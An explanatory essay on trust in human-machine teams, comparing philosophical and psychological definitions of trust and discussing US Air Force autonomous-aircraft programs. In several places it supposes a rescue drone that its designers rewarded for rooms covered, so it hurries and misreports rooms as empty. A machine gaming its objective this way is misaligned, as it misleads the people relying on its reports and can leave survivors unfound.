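# Trust in human-machine teams: what it means and how to judge a machine's intentions, knowledge and self-assessment

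## What trusting a machine teammate involves

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that pursue a common goal and whose tasks depend on one another. Examples include a fighter pilot directing uncrewed aircraft and a radiologist reading scans alongside a diagnostic program. The people in such a team rarely have time to check everything the machine does, so they have to decide how far to trust it. Philosophers have studied trust mostly as something between people, while engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying how operators come to rely on automation or refuse to. The two groups define trust differently, and some of their members doubt that anyone can trust a machine at all. They still agree on a good deal about how trust is built.

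### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust usually involves a trustor, a trustee and a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes the formula "A trusts B to do X" from the political theorist Russell Hardin. People sometimes say they trust someone without naming a task, and philosophers argue about which form is more basic. Most choose the three-part form, but Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother with no task in mind. For a practical decision, the task matters most. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, someone trusts a neighbor to water a plant over the holidays but not to look after a daughter, because failure would be worse. So "do you trust the machine?" has no useful answer until the task and its conditions are specified, such as landing the aircraft at night in a crosswind.

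Trust also requires that something could go wrong, because nobody needs to trust a trustee who is guaranteed to do what is needed. John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under "uncertainty and vulnerability", and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses their definition. Uncertainty means that the trustor cannot be sure what the trustee will do, and there is little of it when the trustor can look up the right answer in a second. Vulnerability means that the trustor loses something if it goes badly, unlike someone who checks a weather forecast with no plans for the day.

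Monitoring weakens trust for the same reason. Suppose someone trusts a colleague to drive straight home, then secretly follows the car the whole way. The trust seems to disappear, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. Buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car is different, because it limits the damage without controlling the driver. A supervisor who checks every output from a machine needs little trust in it, and that is often the right arrangement when checks are quick and easy, but it becomes a problem when checking takes as long as doing the job.

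Reliance is the wider notion. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will perform, whatever one feels about it, and even with some doubts. People rely on chairs and on the weather. When a shelf gives way under a vase, the owner may be disappointed, but it would be odd to feel betrayed. Most philosophers therefore treat trust as reliance plus something else, and they disagree about the something else. For Annette Baier it is the trustee's goodwill, and for Katherine Hawley it is a commitment on the trustee's part. Hawley imagines a person who always brings too much lunch to work, and a colleague who eats the leftovers. The colleague relies on the surplus and has no complaint if one day it fails to appear. Had the two arranged to eat together, the colleague could fairly expect an apology. Whether anything similar can hold between a person and a machine is a dispute of its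 own. (Karen Jones held that people can only rely on machinery, but left room for trust in "artificial" agents.)

Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, made up of the qualities that make trust correct. At a minimum, the trustee must be competent and willing to do what it is trusted to do. Trust is the truster's attitude, so either can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, where the trustee is in fact trustworthy. A commander who had excellent test results for a system that then failed had justified trust that was not well-grounded. Another commander, who had no test results but whose system worked, may have been lucky. An inquiry that looks only at outcomes will punish the first commander, even though only the first had good evidence for trusting the system.

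Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, raise both overtrust and undertrust as risks for the US military. A crew that trusts a machine beyond its abilities acts on bad output, while a crew that trusts it too little ignores good output or does the work twice. Calibration, defined this way, leaves out the machine's goals. If a highly capable machine pursued the wrong goal, depending on it would be a mistake even if a person's trust matched its abilities exactly.

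### Three questions about an adviser

Before acting on advice, you can ask whether the adviser is trying to do what you need (intention), knows how to do it (knowledge), and knows where its knowledge ends (self-assessment). These questions are easiest to see with a doctor.

Suppose a surgeon who is paid per operation recommends one to a patient who would do just as well with rest. The surgeon operates superbly and knows exactly which cases are too difficult to attempt, so neither knowledge nor self-assessment is at fault. The patient gets the wrong advice because the surgeon wants the fee. Further training would not help, but a second opinion from someone with no stake in the operation might.

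A family doctor who wants only the patient's recovery may see a case of a rare tropical disease and admit that any diagnosis would be close to a guess. The doctor has good intentions and accurate self-assessment but lacks the knowledge. This is the mildest of the failures, because the patient then knows to see a specialist.

Then there is the kind and capable doctor who is right nine times in ten and sounds equally sure all ten times. Nine in ten may be a good record, but the patient has no way to pick out the tenth case. A colleague with the same record who hesitates over the right case is worth far more, because the patient can get that one checked. (Self-assessment can fail in the other direction too: a doctor may doubt every diagnosis, the good ones included, and order tests for everybody.)

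Evidence on one question is of little use in answering the others. A patient can judge the surgeon's skill from the success rate but can't learn anything about the fee from it.

There is no standard list of the layers of trust, and this division is only a way of ordering several accounts that researchers built for different purposes. Knowledge and intention correspond roughly to the philosophers' competence and willingness. Self-assessment has no separate place in that pair and could reasonably be counted as part of competence, though the nine-in-ten doctor is a reason to look at it separately. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, whom the National Academies committee cites, describe three different layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Those layers describe where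 the trustor's trust comes from, while intention, knowledge and self-assessment are characteristics of the trustee.

A machine can take the doctor's place. For example, a drone searches the rooms of a damaged building and reports to a rescue leader whether each one is empty. The leader has too few people to search every room, and the structure may shift. If the drone wrongly reports a room as empty and the leader believes it, the crew goes elsewhere and someone stays under the rubble. If the leader believes a wrong report that someone is inside, rescuers enter a dangerous room unnecessarily. In the formula, the leader is A, the drone is B, and X is to report correctly whether a given room is empty, in dust and bad light, after this kind of collapse. Finding its own way out of the building is a different X.

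The drone's report could be unreliable for three different reasons, and the leader would hear the same word in each case. Its designers may have rewarded it for the number of rooms it covers, so that it in effect pursues speed and only glances through each doorway. It may really search for people but miss an arm under fallen plaster, because its software learned from pictures of people standing up. Or it may recognize people well in clear air but keep reporting rooms as empty after dust has covered the camera.

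### Tool or teammate

It makes sense to ask what a drone is trying to do, but not what a flashlight is trying to do, because the drone makes some decisions that the leader does not make for it. The National Academies committee borrows a test from research on human teams, whose members tend to have a lot of autonomy, so that none of them has complete control over the rest. They have to coordinate by interacting with one another, since nobody can script their coordination in advance. By that test, a drone that flies a route the leader drew is close to a tool, and one that picks its own route and decides which rooms to check again is closer to a teammate.

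A team is defined partly by a common goal, but the committee is wary of assuming that one exists. Most research on trust assumes that team members share a goal, but their goals can diverge when conditions change quickly. The committee adds that when a machine acts on information people don't have, they may distrust it even though it performs well. If the drone detects gas and skips the room the leader wanted next, the leader may see only that it didn't follow instructions.

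The word "teammate" covers more than autonomy, and much of the argument over it comes from treating separate questions as one. *Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, a paper by ten researchers for the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026, separates these questions into three perspectives. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a summary from RC Trust, the German research center where two of the ten work, describes them. The functional perspective covers what the system does and how independently it does it. The experiential perspective covers how people perceive and treat the system, for instance whether they regard it as a colleague. The normative perspective covers what role the system should have, who remains accountable and how much control people should keep.

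The answers can differ for the same machine. The drone may search a whole floor alone, and the crew may give it a nickname and speak of it as one of the team. It still cannot be held accountable for missing a survivor, so a person or an organization must be. The risk is that people let one answer determine another without noticing. A system that talks naturally and volunteers suggestions may lead people to treat it as a social partner, whatever its official role. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments, so it does not show how often this happens.

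Some people reject the vocabulary outright. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, objects to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is no longer a tool but an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Harari's claim is mostly about what AI can do, so a person could accept all of it and still insist that responsibility stays with people. For an organization about to deploy such a system, responsibility is the point to get in writing.

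### The US Air Force and its agents

The US Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), cleared for publication in April, commits the service to becoming an "AI-first force" through human-machine teaming. The stated reason is that threats have become too fast and too numerous for human operators to handle alone. The plan will only work if operators accept it. According to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026), getting them comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

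Political leaders have given opposing advice about trusting AI. *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in May Vice President JD Vance warned graduating cadets not to "submit" to AI. In July the former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall gave the opposite advice, quoted in the title of *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026). Neither phrase specifies what the AI should be trusted to do. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, told a conference in September that trust is crucial when an airman has only seconds to respond to a threat. He described a path on which people start inside the decision loop and end up outside it. Hiatt has a commercial interest in this view because he sells such systems.

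In AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), the transcript of a February panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, one of the officers who run the programs, explains how much more the service now delegates to machines. With the Global Hawk, an older surveillance drone, people delegated flying the route and landing. Collaborative combat aircraft, the new uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters, will also choose and carry out tactics, although Colonel Timothy Helfrich called the human decision to use lethal force a red line. Cropsey wants the service to start with narrow decisions whose results a person can still judge by intuition. He compared the process to learning to trust a navigation app, which drivers eventually follow after repeatedly overruling it and losing time. This is a fair picture of how people learn to trust, but pilots in combat cannot learn through repeated mistakes as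 drivers do, because the consequences are worse than a few lost minutes.

That is why simulation matters so much to these programs. Helfrich's team ran the software thousands of times in a virtual environment before flying it. Pilots at first asked for more and more information on their tablets, then asked for less as they gained practice. Helfrich counts this as trust gained, and it probably is, but pilots who trusted the aircraft too much would also ask for less information, so the change alone cannot show whether their trust now matches what the aircraft can do. In the Space Force, Shannon Pallone had the opposite experience. Her program had to take automation out of a system because the battle managers could not see why it had produced its answers.

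Major Greg Search was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of the new aircraft. In an early live test, the software had to hold an altitude and a speed and stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search commanded a heading that the team had planned beforehand. With ordinary aircraft, intervening is the right response because a surprise means a malfunction. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) argues that this no longer holds for agents, whose value lies partly in finding solutions that the operator did not foresee. An unexpected turn may come from a software fault or from a better plan than the pilot's. Search has reviewed the three draft volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft and reports that there is still no guidance that teaches operators to tell the two apart.

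## Choose a definition that can be tested

Researchers have defined trust as something a person does, is willing to do, or thinks, and the choice of definition determines what counts as evidence. Those who define trust as behavior have to watch people work, while those who define it as an opinion have to ask them, and the two methods may give different answers about the same pilot. When Major Search overrode his aircraft's turn, an observer could have logged a loss of trust. Search might have disagreed, because a pilot can think well of the software and still follow a plan made in advance for a wrong turn.

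### Willingness to be vulnerable

One of the two definitions that researchers on trust in AI cite most often comes from the study of managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. This willingness rests on the expectation that the other person will do something important to the one who trusts, whether or not that can be checked.

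This willingness depends on how the trustor sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a company may trust an analyst with a technical problem but not with a first call to an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means sticking to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, which usually rules out someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost. A trustee can lack any one of these qualities while being high in the others. For example, an employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to an able and honest mentor who has no attachment to them, because the mentor might use it for the company's benefit at the employee's expense.

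Neither predictability nor cooperation is enough for trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and will keep bad news to themselves. An employee may also cooperate smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, a crew that uses a machine under orders has not shown that it trusts the machine.

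Being willing to take a risk does not expose the trustor to any risk until they act, and Mayer and colleagues expect them to act when their trust exceeds the risk they see in the situation. Their definition is therefore harder to test than it seems, because a researcher has to measure the trustee's perceived qualities, the trustor's willingness and the risk the trustor takes separately. Mayer and colleagues want risk-taking measured through observed behavior, with monitoring counted as evidence against trust. They consider willingness the hardest part to measure, because it differs both from a good opinion of the trustee and from acting on that opinion.

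One condition of trust is that the trustor perceives the other party as acting with volition, which fits machines awkwardly. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, because the weather is not seen as having volition. But only the trustor's perception matters, so an operator who sees a drone as making its own decisions meets the condition, however the drone actually works.

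### An attitude toward a machine

The other much-cited definition, which the National Academies committee adopted, is that trust is an attitude. Lee and See wrote it with machines in mind in *Trust in automation*, and their "agent" can be a person or automation. They group the information that supports trust under three headings. Performance is what the machine does, including its record of reliability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether they intended the present use.

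A rescue leader could know how many rooms a drone has reported correctly (performance), that its software recognizes people by their outline (process), and that the manufacturer designed it to survey empty warehouses (purpose). The leader could use any one of these facts to guess at the others. For example, a leader who knew only that the drone was designed for empty warehouses would have reason to doubt that it could recognize people or report rooms correctly. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, according to Lee and See, while understanding the trustee's motives makes it sturdier than a good record alone does.

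Some evidence suggests that people distinguish between the bases of trust. In a 1992 experiment that Lee and See describe, people operated a pasteurization system and rated their trust in it on separate scales. Changes in the system's performance most affected the ratings of performance, while the presence of a fault most affected the ratings of process. The bases also don't always develop in the same order. Trust between people often begins with predictability and ends in something like faith. In another experiment, operators' trust developed in the opposite order because they had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw it do anything. A unit that has had the manufacturer's briefing but hasn't yet used the system is in much the same position.

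Lee and See match their bases of trust with the qualities that Mayer and colleagues list: performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. The last pairing is the weakest. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that automation "lacks intentionality" but embodies its designers' intentions, so a question about the machine's goals becomes a question about the designers' goals. That works for a thermostat, but less well for a drone whose designers wanted it to find survivors and rewarded it for the number of rooms it covered. An operator who read the designers' statement of purpose would trust the drone without knowing that it hurries.

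### From belief to action

Some researchers define trust by what people do. The psychologist Morton Deutsch defined it in 1958 as acting on an expectation when one stands to lose more if it fails than one gains if it comes true. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that this rules out ordinary cases for no good reason, since people also trust when the likely gain is larger than the possible loss.

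Behavior is a convenient measure of trust because a computer can log it, but people use machines, or leave them switched off, for reasons unrelated to trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Another may doubt the controller but keep it running because they have three other tasks to do.

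Lee and See reconcile the definitions with a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior. ("Intention" here is the trustor's willingness to depend on the machine, and has nothing to do with what the machine is trying to do.) For the rescue leader, the steps might go like this:

1. **Belief.** The drone found people in two earlier buildings, and dust on the camera makes it less accurate.
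2. **Attitude.** On balance, the drone will help to get everyone out. This is what Lee and See call trust.
3. **Willingness.** The leader is prepared to skip a room that the drone reports as empty. This is what Mayer and colleagues call trust.
4. **Action.** The crew goes elsewhere. This is reliance, and behavioral definitions call it trust.

The leader's workload, the danger of the room and confidence in the crew's own ability to search it also affect whether attitude leads to willingness, and a dead battery can stop willingness from leading to action. Lee and See report experiments in which operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the automation preferred manual control, while those with low self-confidence and more trust preferred the automatic controller. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among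 drivers in an unfamiliar one. A researcher who measured only how much people used the device could have mistaken a difference in the drivers' self-confidence for a difference in the device.

The steps also form a loop, because what people see after acting changes their beliefs. Someone who has switched off a pump's controller can't see how well it would have run the pump. Lee and See suggest this is one reason trust doesn't fully recover after a machine improves. Low use may therefore continue long after engineers have fixed the fault.

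### Weighing the machine against the alternative

A driver who praises a navigation system's rush-hour routes may still take the usual road when it suggests another. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) uses this example to connect the two main definitions of trust. It calls the attitude in Lee and See's definition "perceived trustworthiness" and reserves "trust" for the willingness in Mayer's. In this account, people weigh perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk, and then either trust the system or don't.

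"Perceived risk" has an unusual meaning in this model. It covers everything the person expects to gain or lose without the machine's help, so the driver is really comparing two forecasts of the same thing, arrival at work with the device and arrival without it. That solves a problem Mayer and colleagues left open when they proposed comparing a level of trust with a level of risk, which have no common unit. Wisniewski and colleagues represent each forecast as a probability distribution over outcomes, from comfortably early to badly late. They work through two mornings:

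- On an ordinary morning, the driver has allowed enough time, and an outdated device suggests local roads on the basis of current traffic. Those roads may have filled up by the time the driver reaches them. Staying on the interstate most likely means arriving slightly early, while following the device could mean arriving early or late, with early a little more likely.
- On the other morning, an accident has blocked every lane, and a modern device that forecasts traffic recommends the next exit. Staying very likely means arriving late, and following the device gets the driver to work early.

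The driver doesn't know these odds and has to go by impressions. After a bad experience with the device and a quick trip on the interstate, the driver may stay in the blocked lanes, which Wisniewski and colleagues call inappropriate distrust. They class trust or distrust as appropriate if the driver's decision matches the one the actual odds support, and as inappropriate otherwise.

The model also shows that well-calibrated trust in a machine does not guarantee a good decision. On the ordinary morning, a driver may judge the outdated device accurately and still make the wrong decision to follow it, because they have too little confidence in finding the way alone. A commander who wants to know whether a crew relies on a machine wisely therefore also needs to know the crew's success rate without it.

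The reconciliation changes one of the definitions it joins. For Mayer and colleagues, trust exists before anyone considers the risk, so a driver can trust the device and still decline to use it on the day of an important meeting. Wisniewski and colleagues define trust as the outcome of weighing the risk, so a driver who declines that morning does not trust the device that morning. They leave how people weigh the risk to research on decision making. Two people with identical forecasts may choose differently because one dreads being late and the other hopes to be early. Their paper reports no experiment.

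### Beliefs about the trustee

Some economists have wanted to drop the notion of trust. Oliver Williamson argued that if trusting someone only means thinking it probable enough that they will do the job, the word adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone reply that the probability comes from beliefs about the trustee, and that people need to know those beliefs to predict or improve a decision. In their example, an anxious father who learns that a schoolmate is accompanying his daughter asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing. He would find it odd to ask for the probability of an assault. A probability alone also cannot explain why he cares about the boy's character but not his artistic talent.

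*Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) summarizes a later version of this account, which has three beliefs. The competence belief is that the trustee has the abilities the task requires. The willingness belief is that the trustee will do the task in the circumstances, regardless of its ability. The dependence belief concerns how much the trustor needs the trustee for the task. "Willingness" here means the trustee's willingness, whereas in Mayer's definition it means the trustor's.

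Keeping beliefs about a machine separate helps people choose the right remedy. Suppose two drones each report eight rooms in ten correctly, one because its camera is weak and the other because it hurries. Their probabilities of being right are equal, but a better camera would help only the first. This is a strong argument against using a single trust score to decide what to fix before a deployment.

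The account still needs more testing. Centeio Jorge and colleagues want machines to form such beliefs about their human teammates, but knew of no one who had implemented and tested them between people and AI. The main obstacle is that nobody has a true measure of a person's trustworthiness to compare with the machine's estimate. They plan to judge the estimates by the decisions they lead to, compared with those of simple baselines such as a machine that always trusts and one that never does.

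### How people sort the words

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman (2023) describe using ratings from members of the public to help divide trust into types. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest", and asked people to place each on a scale from trusting an agent to be capable of a task to trusting it not to put you at risk. They expected two clusters but found four, which they named reliable, capable, sincere and ethical.

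In a follow-up, people sorted 32 of the terms, mixed with five irrelevant ones, into bins with those four names and a bin for "other". Between 51% and 88% of them agreed on the leading terms in each bin. The labels could have influenced how people sorted the terms, so for his dissertation Ullman had 92 people sort 41 terms into two to six unlabeled groups and name the groups afterward. About three-quarters made four or more groups, though fewer would have been less work. Their group names matched the earlier clusters, with "honest" and "candid" where the researchers had used "sincere". They also added a group for kindness and care. The revised questionnaire therefore has five scales. Reliable and competent make up performance trust, and ethical, transparent and benevolent make up moral trust.

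That is good evidence about how people understand the words, but not necessarily about how they judge a particular robot. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a measure built from online sorting may not work reliably in real encounters with robots. Malle and Ullman themselves report that scores on the scales usually rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis of the ratings typically finds only two factors. They think Ullman's last experiment may be a reason to keep the finer scales, because news about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence ratings more than any others.

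The broad division between performance and moral trust does appear with a physical robot. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small humanoid robot deliberately violated the trust of 14 people. Their moral trust fell clearly, while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant. The experiment supports a difference between the two, but a moderate drop in performance trust could easily have gone undetected with so few people.

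Moral ratings can also pick up things that are not moral at all. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) had 22 people in Bristol search a mock fire scene for gas leaks with two rovers. For half of them the rovers stopped responding for three minutes, and a screen announced a possible communications problem. Afterward these people's ratings of whether the robots "have integrity" had changed for the worse compared with the other group's, although a broken link is no sign of bad character. The team had also tried to read integrity from behavior, by counting points from shared tasks as a sign of it and points from solo tasks as a sign of selfishness. But the solo points could equally indicate capability, as the researchers acknowledge, and it was the people who earned them. (Malle and Ullman's questionnaire lets people answer "does not fit"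 when a word seems absurd for the machine, which at least avoids forced answers.)

### Where self-assessment goes

The definitions divide trust up differently, and only some of the parts correspond to intention, knowledge and self-assessment.

| Account | What trust is | Intention | Knowledge | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Willingness to be vulnerable | Benevolence, integrity | Ability | No separate place |
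| Lee and See | Attitude | Purpose, mostly the designers' | Performance, most of process | No separate place |
| Behavioral definitions | Acting on an expectation | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Wisniewski and colleagues | Willingness after weighing the alternative | Part of perceived trustworthiness | Part of perceived trustworthiness | Not separated |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | Set of beliefs | Willingness of the trustee | Competence | Trustee's self-confidence, but not its accuracy |
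| Malle and Ullman | Set of expectations | Ethical, benevolent, sincere | Reliable, capable | "Candid" comes closest |

Some of these placements are debatable. Integrity includes consistency, which a machine may lack through poor engineering, and "process" covers both how competently a machine works and what rules it follows. The last column is clearer. Castelfranchi and Falcone include the trustee's self-confidence among the things people form beliefs about, but a very confident trustee can still usually be wrong. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the 16 terms in Malle and Ullman's original questionnaire, and none covers whether the agent knows its limits. Nor does any of the 20 terms in the revision, as given in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024). A candid machine reports its own estimate of its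 chances, but that estimate may be inaccurate.

Even when a questionnaire asks whether a machine knows its limits, averaging can hide the answer. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalyzed two experiments in which a simulated robot scouted buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear. One version of the robot stated its confidence, for instance 78%. The questionnaire, adapted from one that Mayer and Davis wrote for rating managers, included the statement "The robot is aware of its own limitations." The researchers averaged the ratings for this statement with those for 12 others about ability. A robot that earned the top score of 7 on the other 12 and the bottom score of 1 on this one would still average about 6.5, so it would look nearly perfect despite being rated as unaware of its limitations.

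Such ratings have another problem besides averaging. Each robot's sequence of right and wrong advice was fixed in advance, so people with the same version fared differently only because of their own choices. Yet in the first experiment, people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity, even after Gurney and colleagues controlled for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice. People seem to have given the robot credit for their own good decisions. A unit that fills in the questionnaire just after a successful exercise may do the same.

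### Matching the definition to the purpose

The Sandia model is the most useful for deciding whether to field a machine, because it requires an estimate of how the team would do without the machine. The machine's accuracy alone can't show whether the crew should follow it.

Mayer's definition suits the question of whether people will depend on a machine once they can no longer check it. Testing this requires asking a concrete question, such as whether the leader would send the crew elsewhere based on the drone's report alone, and then running an exercise to see whether the leader does. Lee and See's bases of trust suit people who design displays and training, since an operator can learn about performance, process and purpose from a screen or a course. The beliefs described by Castelfranchi and Falcone help explain why a crew refuses to use a good machine or uses a poor one too freely. Malle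 and Ullman's two broad scales can then show whether the doubts are about skill or motives, though the finer scales need more testing before anyone bases a decision on them.

Accident investigators often have only logs, which record whether operators relied on the machine. They should call this reliance rather than trust until they have checked the operators' workload, orders and available time, since any of these could also explain it.

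An organization can't learn from any of these definitions whether its operators think the machine knows when it is likely to be wrong. It has to add that question to the questionnaire and report the answers separately from the ability score. The answers give only the operators' opinion, so the organization also has to test the machine to find out whether that opinion is right.

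## Decide whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Under the psychologists' definitions, a rescue leader can trust a drone. Lee and See allow the trustee to be a machine, and Mayer and colleagues require only that the trustor see the trustee as acting with volition. Most philosophers have been stricter. They think trust is reliance plus something else, usually something a drone doesn't have.

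To find out what trust adds to reliance, philosophers look at what happens when trust fails. A car that breaks down can disappoint its owner but not betray them. As the philosopher Kelsall observes, however, the owner could reasonably feel betrayed by a salesman who had lied about the car. A theory of trust therefore has to explain what the salesman did that a car cannot do.

### Goodwill

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbors used him as a clock. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) quotes her remark that the neighbors might be disappointed if he slept in one day, but that he would not have let them down. They relied on his routine, not on any goodwill toward them. Baier's account also explains why threats are incompatible with trust.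 Someone who forces the truth out of a witness depends on the witness's fear, and can't complain of betrayal if the witness lies anyway.

We trust many people who offer us no goodwill. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's reply that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. One of Kelsall's examples is even harder for Baier to explain. Sarah can trust her mortal enemy Anna to look after her cat because Anna adores cats, even though Anna has no goodwill toward Sarah.

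In 1996, Karen Jones kept the role of goodwill but redefined the trustor's part as optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence. This optimism includes an expectation that the other person will be moved "directly and favourably" by knowing they are being counted on (quoted in Ryan 2020, *In AI We Trust*). Because optimism is partly a feeling, it can lag behind the evidence, which explains why people sometimes can't bring themselves to trust someone with an excellent record.

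Nguyen's own experience is a good test of Jones's view that trust is optimism about goodwill. Another driver lost control on a narrow country highway and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Afterward Nguyen thought no less of the average driver's goodwill and relied on other drivers just as much, but could no longer drive without suspicion. On Jones's view, it seems that Nguyen's trust should have survived the crash. Jones could plausibly reply that the crash destroyed the feeling of optimism but not the opinion that other drivers have goodwill. But then the feeling matters more to trust than goodwill does.

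By either account, the leader can rely on the drone but cannot trust it. The drone has no goodwill toward anyone, and it cannot be moved by the thought that people are counting on it, because it has no such thought. Better cameras would not change this. A crew member who feels that the drone cares about the people under the rubble is wrong.

### Interests and commitments

Russell Hardin based trust on interests rather than goodwill. In his account, to trust someone is to judge that they will include your interests among their own when deciding what to do. He called this encapsulated interest. A mechanic who wants a customer to come back next year has a reason to fix the brakes properly, whatever the mechanic feels about the customer.

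The best counterexample is therapeutic trust, which H. J. N. Horsburgh described in 1960. A shop owner might leave a former thief in charge of the till, despite serious doubts, hoping that being relied on will encourage the thief to be honest. The owner doesn't judge that the thief will protect the owner's interests, so Hardin has to say this isn't trust. Victoria McGeer thinks it is an especially substantial kind of trust, because the owner relies on the thief despite those doubts.

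Taken literally, Hardin's account excludes the drone, which has no interests of its own that could include anyone else's. If "interests" can include whatever goal the software pursues, the account fits a drone better than Baier's does. The leader would then ask whether that goal includes finding people. It does not if the designers rewarded the drone for the number of rooms it covers.

In 2014, Katherine Hawley defined trust without reference to motives. On her account, we trust someone to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Without a commitment, neither trust nor distrust applies. Commitments can be implicit, as when someone who answers a question about whether there is beer in the fridge takes on a commitment to answer truthfully. Hawley's account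 also covers O'Neill's doctor, who has professional commitments with or without goodwill.

However, Nguyen's example of a toddler who unhesitatingly eats whatever his parent hands him is a problem for Hawley's account. It seems unlikely that the toddler first thinks the parent has a commitment. Hawley would have to say that he doesn't trust the parent in her sense, although Baier thought that any adequate account must cover the trust of small children. Nguyen also doubts that broken commitments explain betrayal. When factory staff break a commitment to make working laptops, a customer may be furious, but it would be strange to call this a betrayal.

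When a rescuer reports a room as empty, the rescuer commits to having looked properly. The drone can give the same report without committing to anything. Its manufacturer may have made a commitment, for instance by guaranteeing a detection rate in dust, so under Hawley's account the leader can trust or distrust the manufacturer. A leader who ignores the drone's report is declining to rely on it, as people do with a slow clock, rather than distrusting it.

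### Trust in a climbing rope

Nguyen argues that trust isn't limited to people and other agents. In this account, trusting something to perform means having an unquestioning attitude that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will perform and to deflect questions about that acceptance. People may adopt the attitude after careful testing, and strong evidence can still overturn it, but a minor doubt won't.

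A beginner halfway up a climbing wall relies on the rope to survive but doesn't yet trust it, and keeps wondering whether it will hold. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner builds that trust by having students climb slightly above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly until they are bored, then do the same from a little higher. The rope is no safer than it was at the start, but the students stop thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb.

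A rope cannot have bad motives, so this account needs a different explanation of betrayal. Nguyen says people let trusted things function as parts of themselves, like their own hands or memory, and feel betrayed when such a part fails. That is why people react much more sharply when a car's steering suddenly fails than when a bookshelf collapses, which is only annoying. Earthquake survivors write of being betrayed by the ground. Nguyen doesn't think anyone can morally criticize the ground, and offers the unquestioning attitude as a second form of trust, alongside trust in people.

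Baier's example of reliance without trust, Kant's neighbors setting their clocks by him, is a problem for this account. The neighbors might have done so for years without wondering whether he would appear, in which case they trusted him in Nguyen's sense. Nguyen can accept that result, having proposed two forms of trust, but "betrayal" then refers to both a moral complaint and an unpleasant shock.

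The leader can trust the drone in this way and, after enough correct reports, probably will. When "empty" comes over the radio, the crew moves to the next door. This frees the leader to watch the shifting structure, but nobody pauses to doubt the report, when they might have noticed the dust on the camera. Nguyen describes a modern kind of gullibility, in which people are too quick to let new technology direct what they do. Complex technology can also change without its users noticing. If the manufacturer updates the recognition software overnight, the crew may still trust it the next morning because of the old version's correct reports.

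People can question a machine in general and still trust it in the moment. Nguyen imagines a researcher who studies how memory fails but never questions her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a unit can test the drone hard between missions and act on its reports without hesitation during them.

### Trust without reliance

Baier, Hawley and Nguyen all include reliance in trust. In 2024 Kelsall objected that people often trust someone they don't rely on. In a friendlier version of the cat-sitting example, Tom and Anna are both friends of Sarah's and equally good with cats. Sarah asks Tom because he lives on her street, while Anna lives in the next town, but she may still trust Anna. In another example, a regulator has to apply the same rules to three organizations. One of them is untrustworthy, so the regulator inspects all three closely, but it can still trust the other two.

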